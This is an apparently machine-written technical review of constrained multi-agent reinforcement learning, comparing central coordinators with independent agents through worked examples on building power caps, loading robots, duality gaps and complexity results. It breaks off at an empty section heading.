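# Constraint satisfaction in multi-agent AI with and without a central coordinator

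## Central coordination, shared constraints and how the gap is measured

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents (software controllers, robots or language models) that act in the same environment. Many of these systems have a limit that applies to the whole group, such as a cap on total power draw, a minimum distance between vehicles or a common budget. Constraint satisfaction means staying within that limit while the group does its job. Some systems give this task to a central coordinator, a component that receives information from all agents and sets, checks or combines their decisions. In systems without a coordinator, the agents have to stay within the limit using whatever information each of them has.

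Buildings on one electricity grid are a simple case of agents with a shared constraint. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies a district in which every building has solar power, a battery and its own software agent. The agent observes its building's current demand, its battery charge and the grid price, then decides how much energy to take from the grid, how much to take from the battery, and whether to postpone any demand. Average grid use across the district must stay below a threshold, but no building can check this because none sees what the others draw. Suppose three buildings share 30 kW and one of them draws 12 kW. Whether that is too much depends on how much the other two are drawing. A coordinator with access to all three meters could add up the readings and check the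 total. Without a coordinator, the district may pay more for its energy, exceed the cap more often, or both.

### From a joint controller to independent learning

Most of the controlled evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts multi-agent methods by when they use information from all agents: in both training and operation, in training only, or never. The last group is worth dividing again by whether the agents can communicate with each other.

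| Arrangement | Available in training | Available in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint controller | All observations and actions | All observations; one policy chooses every agent's action |
| Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) | Global information | Each agent's local information |
| Fully decentralized, with communication | Local information and messages from neighbors | Local information and messages from neighbors |
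| Independent learning | Each agent's own observations and rewards | Each agent's own observations |

Amato notes that a joint controller can potentially outperform the alternatives because it has the most information. However, it needs fast and reliable links to every agent, and its task grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five possible actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions. Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) avoids this and is the dominant approach for cooperative agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as a design principle that covers many algorithms, and to Amato's knowledge nobody has defined it formally. The label therefore covers methods whose agents share very little during training as well as methods that first learn a complete joint policy and then break it into parts. Fully decentralized systems with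 communication depend heavily on the communication radius κ, which is the maximum number of links across which an agent can receive information. At κ = 1, an agent receives information only from its immediate neighbors.

In *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a system "decentralized" if its agents do not communicate and "distributed" if they do. They say the literature has no consensus on either word, and they cite work that uses "fully decentralized" for agents that exchange messages over a network.

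Training and operation can be centralized separately. CTDE agents and independent learners both act alone once they are in service, so comparing them measures how much global information helps during training, but doesn't test a coordinator in operation. For the district, such a comparison bears on whether the engineers should pool data from all buildings when they develop the software, but not on whether the district should install a controller that reads all the meters every hour. Independent training can also be combined with central coordination in operation. As a reference point, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues ran independently learned policies under a single price signal computed from the whole district's consumption. An orchestrator that assigns subtasks to a team of language-model agents and merges the results is also a coordinator in operation, however the models behind the agents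 were trained.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman. At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, the agents take actions $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a cost $c$ before it moves at random to the next state. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

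$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The goal is to maximize expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below the limit $d$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In the district, the reward is the negative of the electricity bill and the cost is the energy drawn from the grid.

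With several agents, $a_t$ is the list of everyone's actions. A joint controller may choose that list in any way it likes. Agents that act alone can only produce a product policy, in which their random choices are independent of one another, given the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

If each agent sees only part of the state, its factor of the joint policy can depend only on that part. Decentralization therefore shrinks the set of available policies without changing the reward or the constraint limit. CTDE agents and independent learners choose from the same set, so any difference between them comes from how well they learn.

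### Which kind of limit

The formula above limits an average. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call this the most widely adopted form in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, and it suits resources for which a brief spike does no harm. However, a limit on the average guarantees little about any single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. Under a strict limit of five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly five units of damage. If the limit applies to the average instead, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. The average damage is then five, but about one episode in six does no damage and about one in seven does more than ten units.

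Hard constraints must hold with certainty at every step: $c(s_t,a_t)\le d$ for all $t$. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of torque limits in robots and minimum distances between vehicles, where a single breach can wreck the hardware. Learning alone rarely achieves this certainty, so engineers often add an external filter that corrects unsafe actions before the agent carries them out.

A probabilistic constraint lies between the two. It limits the chance that the system ever enters an unsafe state during a run, for example to 5%. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expected number at or below 0.05 therefore guarantees the 5% limit, but a system can meet the 5% limit with a higher expected number. For example, a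 drone that strays in 4% of its flights, for ten steps each time, meets the limit with an expected number of 0.4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses that the two formulations are not equivalent. Designers who replace the probabilistic constraint with a limit on the expected number may end up with an overcautious system, and the reward lost to that caution is unrelated to centralization.

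It also matters who can check the limit. Garg and colleagues separate local safety properties, such as a robot's own speed limit or its distance from a wall, from global ones, which involve the joint state. Global limits are coupled constraints. Some are pairwise, such as the rule that any two robots must stay more than a distance $r_s$ apart, and others involve the whole group. In one task in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), four vehicles must stay connected: when they are joined by the shortest possible set of links, the longest link may never exceed 3.325 meters. A robot with a range sensor can measure the gap to its nearest neighbor, though it controls only its own motion, whereas a building has no sensor for the district's total.

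### Critics, prices and consensus steps

Three devices recur in attempts to learn under a coupled constraint. One is the critic, which estimates how good an action is during training so that the policy can shift toward better ones. Constrained methods often keep one critic for reward and another for cost. A decentralized critic uses only one agent's observations. For a building's critic, the same behavior at six in the evening leads to a breach on some days and not on others, and the difference looks like noise. A centralized critic uses every agent's observations and can link the breach to the other buildings' consumption. Amato points out that it estimates the value of the decentralized policies, as it should, and not that of a joint controller. It is also used only in training, so it can help agents learn better policies but cannot give them information during operation.

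A centralized critic does not automatically determine which agent should change course. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots carrying one payload toward an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty for the collision, their corrections conflict and the group gets stuck. Their method divides the penalty according to how strongly each robot's action influenced the constraint violation.

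The Lagrange multiplier, written λ, puts a price on using up the constraint. The agents no longer maximize reward alone but

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

and after each round of learning the price moves with the violation:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If cost exceeds the limit, λ goes up and the agents have more reason to economize. If there is slack, λ falls, though never below zero. The update needs $J_c$, the total for the whole group, and a coordinator can simply add it up.

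Without a coordinator, each agent can hold its own copy of the price λ and compare its own use with an equal share of the limit. The copies then drift apart, so in a consensus step each agent moves its copy toward the average of its neighbors' copies. A small example of the rule that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use has three buildings in a row, A, B and C, and each exchanges prices only with the buildings next to it. The cap is 30 kW, so each share is 10 kW. All prices start at 1, the price step size is 0.1, and in a consensus step each building moves its price halfway toward its neighbors' average.

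| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid use (kW) | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Price after own update | 1.600 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| After one consensus step | 1.300 | 1.075 | 0.850 |
| After two consensus steps | 1.188 | 1.075 | 0.963 |

The spread between the highest and lowest price halves with every step, from 0.9 to 0.45 to 0.225, although A and C never exchange a message. The prices approach a common value of 1.075. A coordinator that used the average overrun of 1 kW per building would have set 1.1. The two values differ because B has two neighbors and so counts twice in the average. If the buildings skipped the consensus steps, A's price would keep rising as long as A drew more than 10 kW, while C's would fall to zero. Each building would in effect face a private cap of 10 kW, and A could not use C's spare 3 kW.

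### The two gaps and what distorts them

Two gaps measure what a group loses without central coordination. The performance gap is the reward or task success of the more centralized method minus that of the less centralized one. The safety gap is the constraint violation of the less centralized method minus that of the more centralized one. Both gaps are positive when the less centralized method did worse. For a limit on average cost, violation is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, $\max(0, J_c-d)$, so it is zero when cost is below the limit. For a hard rule, violation is the rate of breaches, such as the share of episodes with at least one.

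The performance gap and the constraint violation are hard to interpret separately. Suppose a coordinated district pays $100 a day and stays within its power cap, while an uncoordinated one pays $97 and exceeds the cap by 2 kW. The performance gap of −$3 a day appears to favor decentralization, but the saving may come entirely from exceeding the cap.

The opposite error is to call a system safe when it has stopped working. Garg and colleagues distinguish safety, meaning that "something bad never happens", from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies most safety rules, and the buildings of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, when they could not communicate, stayed under the cap only by postponing demand indefinitely. Averaging safety and task completion separately can hide this problem. In the payload task with one obstacle, Zheng and colleagues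 tested MAPPO-Lagrangian, a standard CTDE method with a multiplier. It reached the goal in 33.9% of episodes and kept the payload clear of the obstacle in 33.4%, but did both in only 7.0%. The payload therefore never reached the goal in roughly four out of five of the episodes in which it stayed clear of the obstacle. In their traffic task, MAPPO-Lagrangian and another constrained CTDE method limited congestion about as well as the new method did, but completed only 42.5% and 47.6% as many trips as an unconstrained system, compared with 71.4% for the new method. All of these methods train centrally, so the results don't isolate the effect of decentralization, but they show why a study should report how often a system meets both the goal and the limit in the same episode.

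Unequal information is harder to spot because the labels "centralized" and "decentralized" don't show what information each algorithm uses. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) criticizes existing decentralized algorithms for often assuming access to the global state. Using one of these algorithms as the decentralized method in a comparison will make the gap look too small. The gap can also look too large if the centralized trainer reads the simulator's true state, including facts that no real coordinator could observe.

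Compute and tuning can also distort the result. Zheng and colleagues gave all methods the same number of simulated steps in each task, 15 million for payload transport and 20 million for traffic. This equalizes experience but not compute, because their own method also differentiates through the simulated dynamics of every episode. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers and found that published results for QMIX, a popular CTDE algorithm, varied widely on the same StarCraft battle maps. On the map they studied most closely, training length and software version explained part of the spread, but results differed even among papers that reported the same settings.

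Results can also vary a good deal by chance when researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices. A third of the papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed gave no proper measure of this uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues found that confidence intervals narrow quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and settled on ten. This matches the textbook formula, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Zheng and colleagues used six seeds, which is ample for their one-obstacle result, where their method reached the goal without contact in 35.6% of episodes against 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles the figures are 3.5% and 2.2%, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.0 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

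The choice of tasks can affect results as much as the choice of seeds. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalyzed a well-known comparison on 14 StarCraft maps, QMIX beat VDN, a simpler CTDE method, as the original study had reported. On six of those maps, with the usual mix of easy, medium and hard ones, the difference disappeared.

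## What independently acting agents cannot satisfy, in theory

Some of the loss from decentralization would remain even with perfect training. Independent agents can produce only product policies, in which each agent makes its random choices separately. Under some coupled constraints, the best product policy either earns less reward than a joint controller would or cannot meet the limit at all. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves this for agents that all see the full state of the environment, so missing information does not cause the loss. The loss arises because meeting a limit on an average often requires random choices, which independent agents cannot coordinate.

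### Why independent choices change the problem

The proof describes a policy by how often it leads to each situation. The occupation measure ν of a policy is a table with one entry for every pair of state $s$ and joint action $a$. The entry is the share of time, discounted by γ, that the system spends in $s$ while the agents do $a$:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_{\pi}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

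Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these entries. A joint controller's table has to meet only a few other conditions: no entry is negative, the entries add up to 1, and the time spent in each state matches the rate at which the system starts there or arrives from elsewhere. These conditions are all linear, so finding the joint controller's best table is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The possible tables also form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also a possible table.

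Independent agents have to satisfy an extra condition. With one state and two agents that each choose 0 or 1, the table has four entries, and the choices are independent exactly when

$$\nu_{00}\,\nu_{11}=\nu_{01}\,\nu_{10}.$$

This equation is quadratic, and the tables that satisfy it do not form a convex set. If both agents always choose 0, then $\nu_{00}=1$, the other entries are zero, and the equation holds. It also holds if both always choose 1. The average of these two tables has $\nu_{00}=\nu_{11}=1/2$, so the left side is 1/4, the right side is 0, and the equation fails. The agents can produce that average only by switching between 0 and 1 together.

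With more agents and states, there is an equation of this kind for every state and joint action, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem. The difficulty arises only with both several agents and a limit. A single agent with limits only has to solve the linear program. Several agents without limits always have an optimal deterministic policy, which picks one joint action in each state, so they have no random choices to coordinate.

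### The duality gap

The nonconvex set causes trouble for learning with Lagrange multipliers. Chen and colleagues write each limit as a lower bound on a safety score, $V_k(\pi)\ge\xi_k$, which is a cost limit with the sign reversed. With $V_0$ for total reward, the objective at prices λ is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(V_k(\pi)-\xi_k\big),$$

and the duality gap is

$$\Delta=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)\;-\;\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}L(\pi,\lambda).$$

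The second term is the best reward within the limits, because the minimum over λ is minus infinity for any policy that breaks a limit. In the first term, the policy responds freely to each λ, and the designer then picks the λ that gives the lowest result. The first term is never smaller than the second. When they are equal, Δ is zero and strong duality holds, which justifies searching for the right λ.

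Strong duality holds for a single agent under mild conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that it also holds approximately for sufficiently flexible policies with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. But central control does not always guarantee strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that it can fail even for a single agent that must satisfy its constraint when its model of the environment is uncertain.

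To see what happens with several agents, compare them with a joint controller at the same fixed prices. The limits have now become part of an adjusted reward, so there is a deterministic best response, and independent agents can carry it out as well as a joint controller can. The first term of Δ is therefore the same for both. For the joint controller strong duality holds, so this term equals the best reward it can earn within the limits. It follows that for independent agents

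$$\Delta=V_0(\text{best joint policy})-V_0(\text{best product policy}),$$

where both policies respect the limits. The duality gap is thus exactly the performance gap between a joint controller and the best independent agents. It is positive when every optimal joint policy correlates the agents' choices, and zero otherwise. If only one agent has to randomize, for example, it can toss a private coin and the group loses nothing.

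More flexible networks do not remove the gap. According to *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), if each agent's network can approximate any policy for that agent to within some error, the group can approximate any product policy to within the sum of those errors. The group still cannot represent correlated policies. Chen and colleagues also point to a similar gap in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024), where the agents compete.

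### Two robots and two loading bays

A small example proves that the gap can be positive. It has one state, two agents and two actions, 0 and 1. The agents can be thought of as two robots that can only lift a crate together, at bay 0 or bay 1. In each step they earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same bay and 0 otherwise. Lifts at bay 0 count toward one safety score and lifts at bay 1 toward another, and each score must be at least 1/8. The discount factor is 1/2, so the steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the highest possible total reward is their sum, 2.

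Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two robots choose bay 0, the same in every step. Their problem is

$$\max_{p,q}\;2pq+2(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2pq\ge\tfrac18,\quad 2(1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac18 .$$

Without the limits, both robots would go to the same bay every time and earn 2. The limits also require some lifts at the other bay, where independent robots meet only by chance. Suppose they favor bay 1 and make only the required lifts at bay 0, so that $pq=1/16$. The reward is then highest when $p+q$ is smallest, which happens at $p=q=1/4$. They meet at bay 0 in 1/16 of the steps and at bay 1 in 9/16, so their total reward is $2\times 10/16=5/4$. The mirror image, $p=q=3/4$, earns the same, and no other independent policy does as well.

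Now suppose both robots see the same fair coin toss before each step, and go to bay 0 on heads and bay 1 on tails. They always meet, so they earn 2, and each bay's score is 1. The duality gap is $2-5/4=3/4$, so acting independently reduces the reward by 37.5%. With a biased coin, the robots still satisfy both limits and earn 2 as long as the probability of heads is from 1/16 to 15/16.

Chen and colleagues work out the example only for limits of 1/8, but direct calculation extends it to other limits. If both limits are ξ, independent robots can meet them only up to ξ = 1/2, because $\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$ never exceeds 1. Robots with a shared coin can meet them up to ξ = 1, because their two scores add up to 2. For ξ up to 1/2, the best independent reward is $2x^2+2(1-x)^2$ with $x=\sqrt{\xi/2}$.

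| Limit for each bay | Best reward, independent robots | Best reward, shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 0.125 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.32 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | Cannot meet both limits | 2 |
| 1 | Cannot meet both limits | 2 |

Even a limit of 0.02, which requires each bay to reach only 1% of the highest possible score, makes independent robots lose 18% of their reward. For limits up to 0.5, the whole loss is a performance gap. For limits between 0.5 and 1, there is a safety gap because independent robots cannot avoid a violation. With limits of 0.75, the bay with the lower score gets at most 0.5, so it falls short by at least 0.25.

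### Why prices make the robots flip

The primal-dual algorithm, the usual method with Lagrange multipliers, finds the best policy for the current multipliers, updates the multipliers and repeats. In the loading example, the best policy sends both robots to bay 0 every time if the multiplier for bay 0 is at least as large as the one for bay 1, and to bay 1 every time otherwise.

Suppose both prices start at 0 and the price step size is 0.1, as in Chen and colleagues' simulation. In the first round both robots choose bay 0, so bay 1 has a score of 0 and falls short by 1/8. Its price rises to 0.0125 while the price for bay 0 stays at 0, so both robots choose bay 1 in the second round. Bay 0 now falls short by 1/8, its price rises to 0.0125, and the price for bay 1 drops back to 0. The robots return to bay 0 in the third round and the cycle repeats forever, with every policy in it breaking one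 of the two limits.

No other prices would solve this, because $p=q=1/4$ is not the best response to any of them. The consensus steps of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues wouldn't help either, because these two robots already act on the same prices.

The average over many rounds looks much better than any single round. If the robots jointly draw a round number before each run and use the policy from that round, they meet every time and satisfy both limits on average over runs, because the draw works as a shared coin flip. If each robot draws its own round number, they miss each other in half of the runs and earn only 1. If an engineer picks one round and installs its policy permanently, one bay never gets a lift.

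### What the algorithms can guarantee

Chen and colleagues derive a general guarantee for the primal-dual algorithm, provided that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. After $T$ rounds, the reward falls short of the best product policy's by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The total constraint violation, with each violation weighted by a cap on its Lagrange multiplier, is at most 2Δ plus a term that shrinks at the same rate. Earlier analyses of the algorithm for several agents showed only that it approaches a point where small policy changes bring no improvement, and gave no bound on violation.

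The violation bound is best read as applying to the average over rounds, although the theorem applies it to the violations of individual rounds. In the loading example, one bay is short by 1/8 in every round. The largest margin that independent robots can have on both limits is 3/8, which makes the theorem's weights about 14.7 and the weighted violation about 1.83. That is more than 2Δ = 1.5, and it doesn't shrink with more rounds. The problem seems to be that the proof uses different comparison prices in each round after treating them as fixed in an earlier step.

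The same paper proposes a primal algorithm, which uses no Lagrange multipliers. In each round the agents check the safety scores in random order and stop at the first one that is too low by more than a set tolerance. Every agent then adjusts its policy to raise that score, or to raise the reward if no score is that low. Each agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by $\exp(\alpha Q)$ and rescales, where α is a step size and $Q$ estimates the group's total for the score or reward being raised if the agent takes that action now and the others follow their current policies.

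This avoids the duality gap but introduces a different error, which comes from the advantage gap. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average. The advantage gap ζ is the largest possible difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the agents' separate advantages. It is zero only if the value of every joint action is a sum of one term per agent. The loading example is far from meeting this condition. If both robots always go to bay 1, each one loses 1 by switching to bay 0 alone, so the separate advantages add up to −2. If they switch together, they lose nothing, so the joint advantage is 0.

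For the primal algorithm, both the shortfall in reward and the violation shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{M/T}$ for $M$ agents, down to an error proportional to $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the loading example, direct calculation puts that error at 8 for the violation, but no violation there can exceed 1/8, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In simulations from five starting points with a step size of 0.001, the algorithm still settled close to $p=q=1/4$ and met both limits after about 2,500 rounds. The proof of this convergence covers only starting points fairly near that solution. Because the robots still act independently, they can earn at most 5/4.

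A second example has the opposite results. The robots now earn a reward only when they meet at bay 0, and the single safety score counts meetings at either bay. This score must reach 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the robots have to meet at least 90% of the time. The best policy is for both to go to bay 0 every time, which needs no randomness, so the duality gap is zero. The primal-dual algorithm finds this policy in the first round.

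The primal algorithm never finds an acceptable policy if it starts with $p+q=1$. Suppose the first robot chooses bay 0 with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The safety score is too low, so both adjust their policies to meet more often. The first robot shifts toward bay 1, where the second usually is, and the second shifts toward bay 0 by the same amount. The probabilities approach $p=q=1/2$, where neither robot can improve the score by changing alone, and the score never rises above 1.

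Only robots that start exactly on that line fail completely, but those that start on one side of it also do badly. In a direct calculation with small steps, robots that start with $p+q$ above 1 end up at bay 0, the best solution. Robots that start below 1 settle near bay 1 and earn less than 0.01 out of 2. To reach bay 0, they would have to pass through policies under which they meet too rarely, and the algorithm reverses each time the score drops below the limit. The loss is due entirely to learning, since independent robots can carry out the best policy.

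### A shared signal instead of a controller

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) doesn't recover the reward the robots lose by choosing independently. A centralized critic may help them find $p=q=1/4$ sooner, but once deployed they still choose separately and can earn at most 5/4.

A shared random signal can remove the loss without a controller. When all agents see the full state, they can reproduce any joint policy by storing the same list of joint actions and probabilities for each state and using a common random number to select an entry. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, call the source of such a signal a correlation device. They point out that a designer can generate the random numbers in advance and give every agent a copy, so the agents don't need to communicate during operation.

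Sometimes a shared clock is enough. If the loading robots go to bay 0 in the first step and to bay 1 in every later step, each bay's score is 1 and the total reward is 2. The figure of 5/4 applies to policies that depend only on the state, the kind Chen and colleagues study. Bernstein and colleagues give a similar example without constraints, in which two agents cannot tell which of two states they are in. Without memory, independent agents lose at least $R/2$ per step on average, where $R$ is the size of the reward or penalty. If a shared signal picks one of two joint actions at random, they break even. If each agent instead remembers its last action and alternates, they earn $R$ in every step. Bernstein and colleagues prove that enough memory can always replace a correlation device when only reward matters, though how much memory is needed is an open problem.

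Memory doesn't help when there is only one decision. Suppose only the first lift counts and each bay's limit is 1/16. Independent robots then earn at most 5/8, while robots with a shared coin earn 1. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, state that strong duality holds for teams that randomize independently, even if each agent sees different things. The one-decision version contradicts this, because it meets their assumptions and, by direct calculation, has a duality gap of 3/8. The original loading example doesn't contradict it, because their agents can use a clock and remember the past. Their proof relies on a theorem that requires a convex set of policies, and they appear to assume that independent mixtures of policies form one.

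A shared signal carries no information about what the other agents observe. Suppose the power cap in the building district lets only two of three buildings charge their batteries at once. The buildings can use a common random number to choose which one waits, but two of them cannot learn from it that the third building's battery is empty.

### Agents that see different things

Finding a good policy becomes much harder when each agent sees only part of the state. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) measures this increase in difficulty for the problem of deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given reward over a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. The problem has no safety constraint, and adding one cannot make the general case easier.

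| Who decides | What they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | The full state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete: among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| Two or more agents | Each its own part | NEXP-complete: among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time |

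P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case with two or more agents, even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the full state. A coordinator that collected those observations at every step would face the P-complete problem in the first row.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square board, in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Each of two agents receives the location of one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The group is penalized if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling. A controller that knew both squares would need only two tiles that fit together, but the agents must agree on a complete tiling beforehand because neither knows which square the other received. Both the board and this plan can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

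The number of possible plans also grows extremely fast in ordinary problems. Over five steps, an agent with two possible observations and two actions has 31 situations to plan for, one for each sequence of observations it could have seen before a decision. That makes $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, deterministic policies for one agent and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations for two. CTDE does not avoid the complexity result, because that result already assumes that a single planner with a complete model of the environment chooses all the policies in advance.

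### How far the worst cases reach

NEXP-completeness describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly. Engineers can't use it to predict how much reward a practical algorithm will lose on a particular problem. Many real problems have structure that the tiling puzzle lacks. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), Goldman and Zilberstein sorted decentralized problems by their structure and found complexity classes ranging from NEXP to P. If the agents' observations together reveal the state, and no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe, the problem is NP-complete. If the agents also share a single goal state and every action reduces the reward by the same amount, it is P-complete. The building district has some of this structure, since charging one battery doesn't change the charge of another. But its buildings share a power cap, and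 the classification covers problems with shared rewards and no such limits.

The duality gap also depends on the kind of limit. A hard rule forbids certain joint actions in certain states, such as two robots entering the same doorway at once. Removing the forbidden actions leaves an unconstrained problem, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Agents that see the full state and have agreed on that policy can follow it independently without any loss. Any loss under a hard rule must therefore come from missing information or imperfect learning.

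Limits on averages don't always cause a loss. Chen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a four-by-four grid where two agents travel from the same start to the same target and must not collide on the way. The best solution sends them along two different fixed paths, so the duality gap is zero. The primal-dual algorithm reached the best possible reward within 3 rounds and the primal algorithm within 70. Chen and colleagues then relaxed the limit slightly, from −1 to −1.1, to allow a small risk of collision. This made the duality gap positive, because the best policy could use that allowance by randomizing. The safety score became less stable under every algorithm they tested and occasionally fell below the limit, although both of their own algorithms still came close to the best reward.

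## Guarantees for learning a shared constraint without a coordinator

Independent agents that could satisfy a coupled constraint still have to find policies that do so. This is hard because they are all learning at once, so a policy that was safe in one round may cause a violation in the next. Researchers have proved that several algorithms can cope with this, all of which give the agents some information about the group, such as whose turn it is to learn, the neighbors' policies, a common price or the current value of the constraint. Agents do not need this information for limits that each can check alone, and *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (2024) covers that case with agents that act independently.

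### Potential games and their equilibria

Most of the proofs concern constrained Markov potential games, a class that Alatur and colleagues introduced. Each agent $i$ has its own expected total reward $J_i$, and a single function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential, records the effect of any change that one agent makes alone:

$$J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

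Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. The agents usually don't know Φ. If they all have the same reward, that reward is the potential, so cooperative teams belong to this class. Some groups with separate interests also belong to it, such as drivers who each want the fastest route through the same streets. The coupled constraint is a limit on expected total cost, $J_c(\pi)\le d$.

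The algorithms search for a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy within the limit where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy while keeping the group within the limit. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, an agent can gain at most ε this way. Any joint policy that maximizes Φ within the limit is an equilibrium, but other equilibria can have a much lower Φ.

A proof that agents reach a feasible equilibrium does not limit how far their reward can fall below the best they could earn together. Suppose again that the two loading robots must meet at least 90% of the time, at either bay, but earn a reward only when they meet at bay 0. If both always go to bay 1, they satisfy the constraint and earn nothing. If one robot switches to bay 0 alone, it still earns nothing and the two no longer meet. Always going to bay 1 is therefore an equilibrium with a reward of 0, although they could earn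 2 by both going to bay 0.

### Learning in turns

Alatur and colleagues' algorithm starts from a joint policy that satisfies the constraint. In each round, every agent finds the best policy for itself that still satisfies the constraint, assuming the others don't change theirs. The agents then compare their gains, and only the one with the largest gain switches to its new policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than ε/2.

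Because the other agents keep their policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, for which Lagrange multipliers work. Every switch raises Φ by more than ε/2. With $n$ agents that each earn at most 1 per step for $H$ steps, Φ can rise by at most $nH$, so the agents need at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. Three buildings that plan 24 hourly steps with ε = 1 would need at most 144 rounds.

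The agents have to stay within the limit throughout. If one agent leaves the group slightly over it, the next may be unable to bring the group back under it alone, and the algorithm can get stuck at a policy that breaks the constraint. In a test on a small grid, two agents were allowed an average of 0.1 collisions per episode. They started with none and ended close to the limit, whereas one solution found with Lagrange multipliers for the whole group had a collision in every episode.

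A safe starting policy can be hard to find. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, point out that the search can be NP-hard even for two players. It is easy in the building district because total power is the sum of what each building draws and no building affects another's battery, so each can start with the policy that draws the least power. With a single limit of any other form, a planner can treat the agents as one controller and compute the joint policy that minimizes the constrained quantity, but this requires central planning before learning starts.

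If the agents don't know how the environment responds to their actions, they also need samples. Alatur and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, a number proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is enough if the agents have a simulator they can start from any state. If they must explore the real environment without breaking the limit, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{-5}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by about 32. In both cases something has to schedule the turns and compare the gains, which amounts to a small central coordinator during training.

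### Passing policies between neighbors

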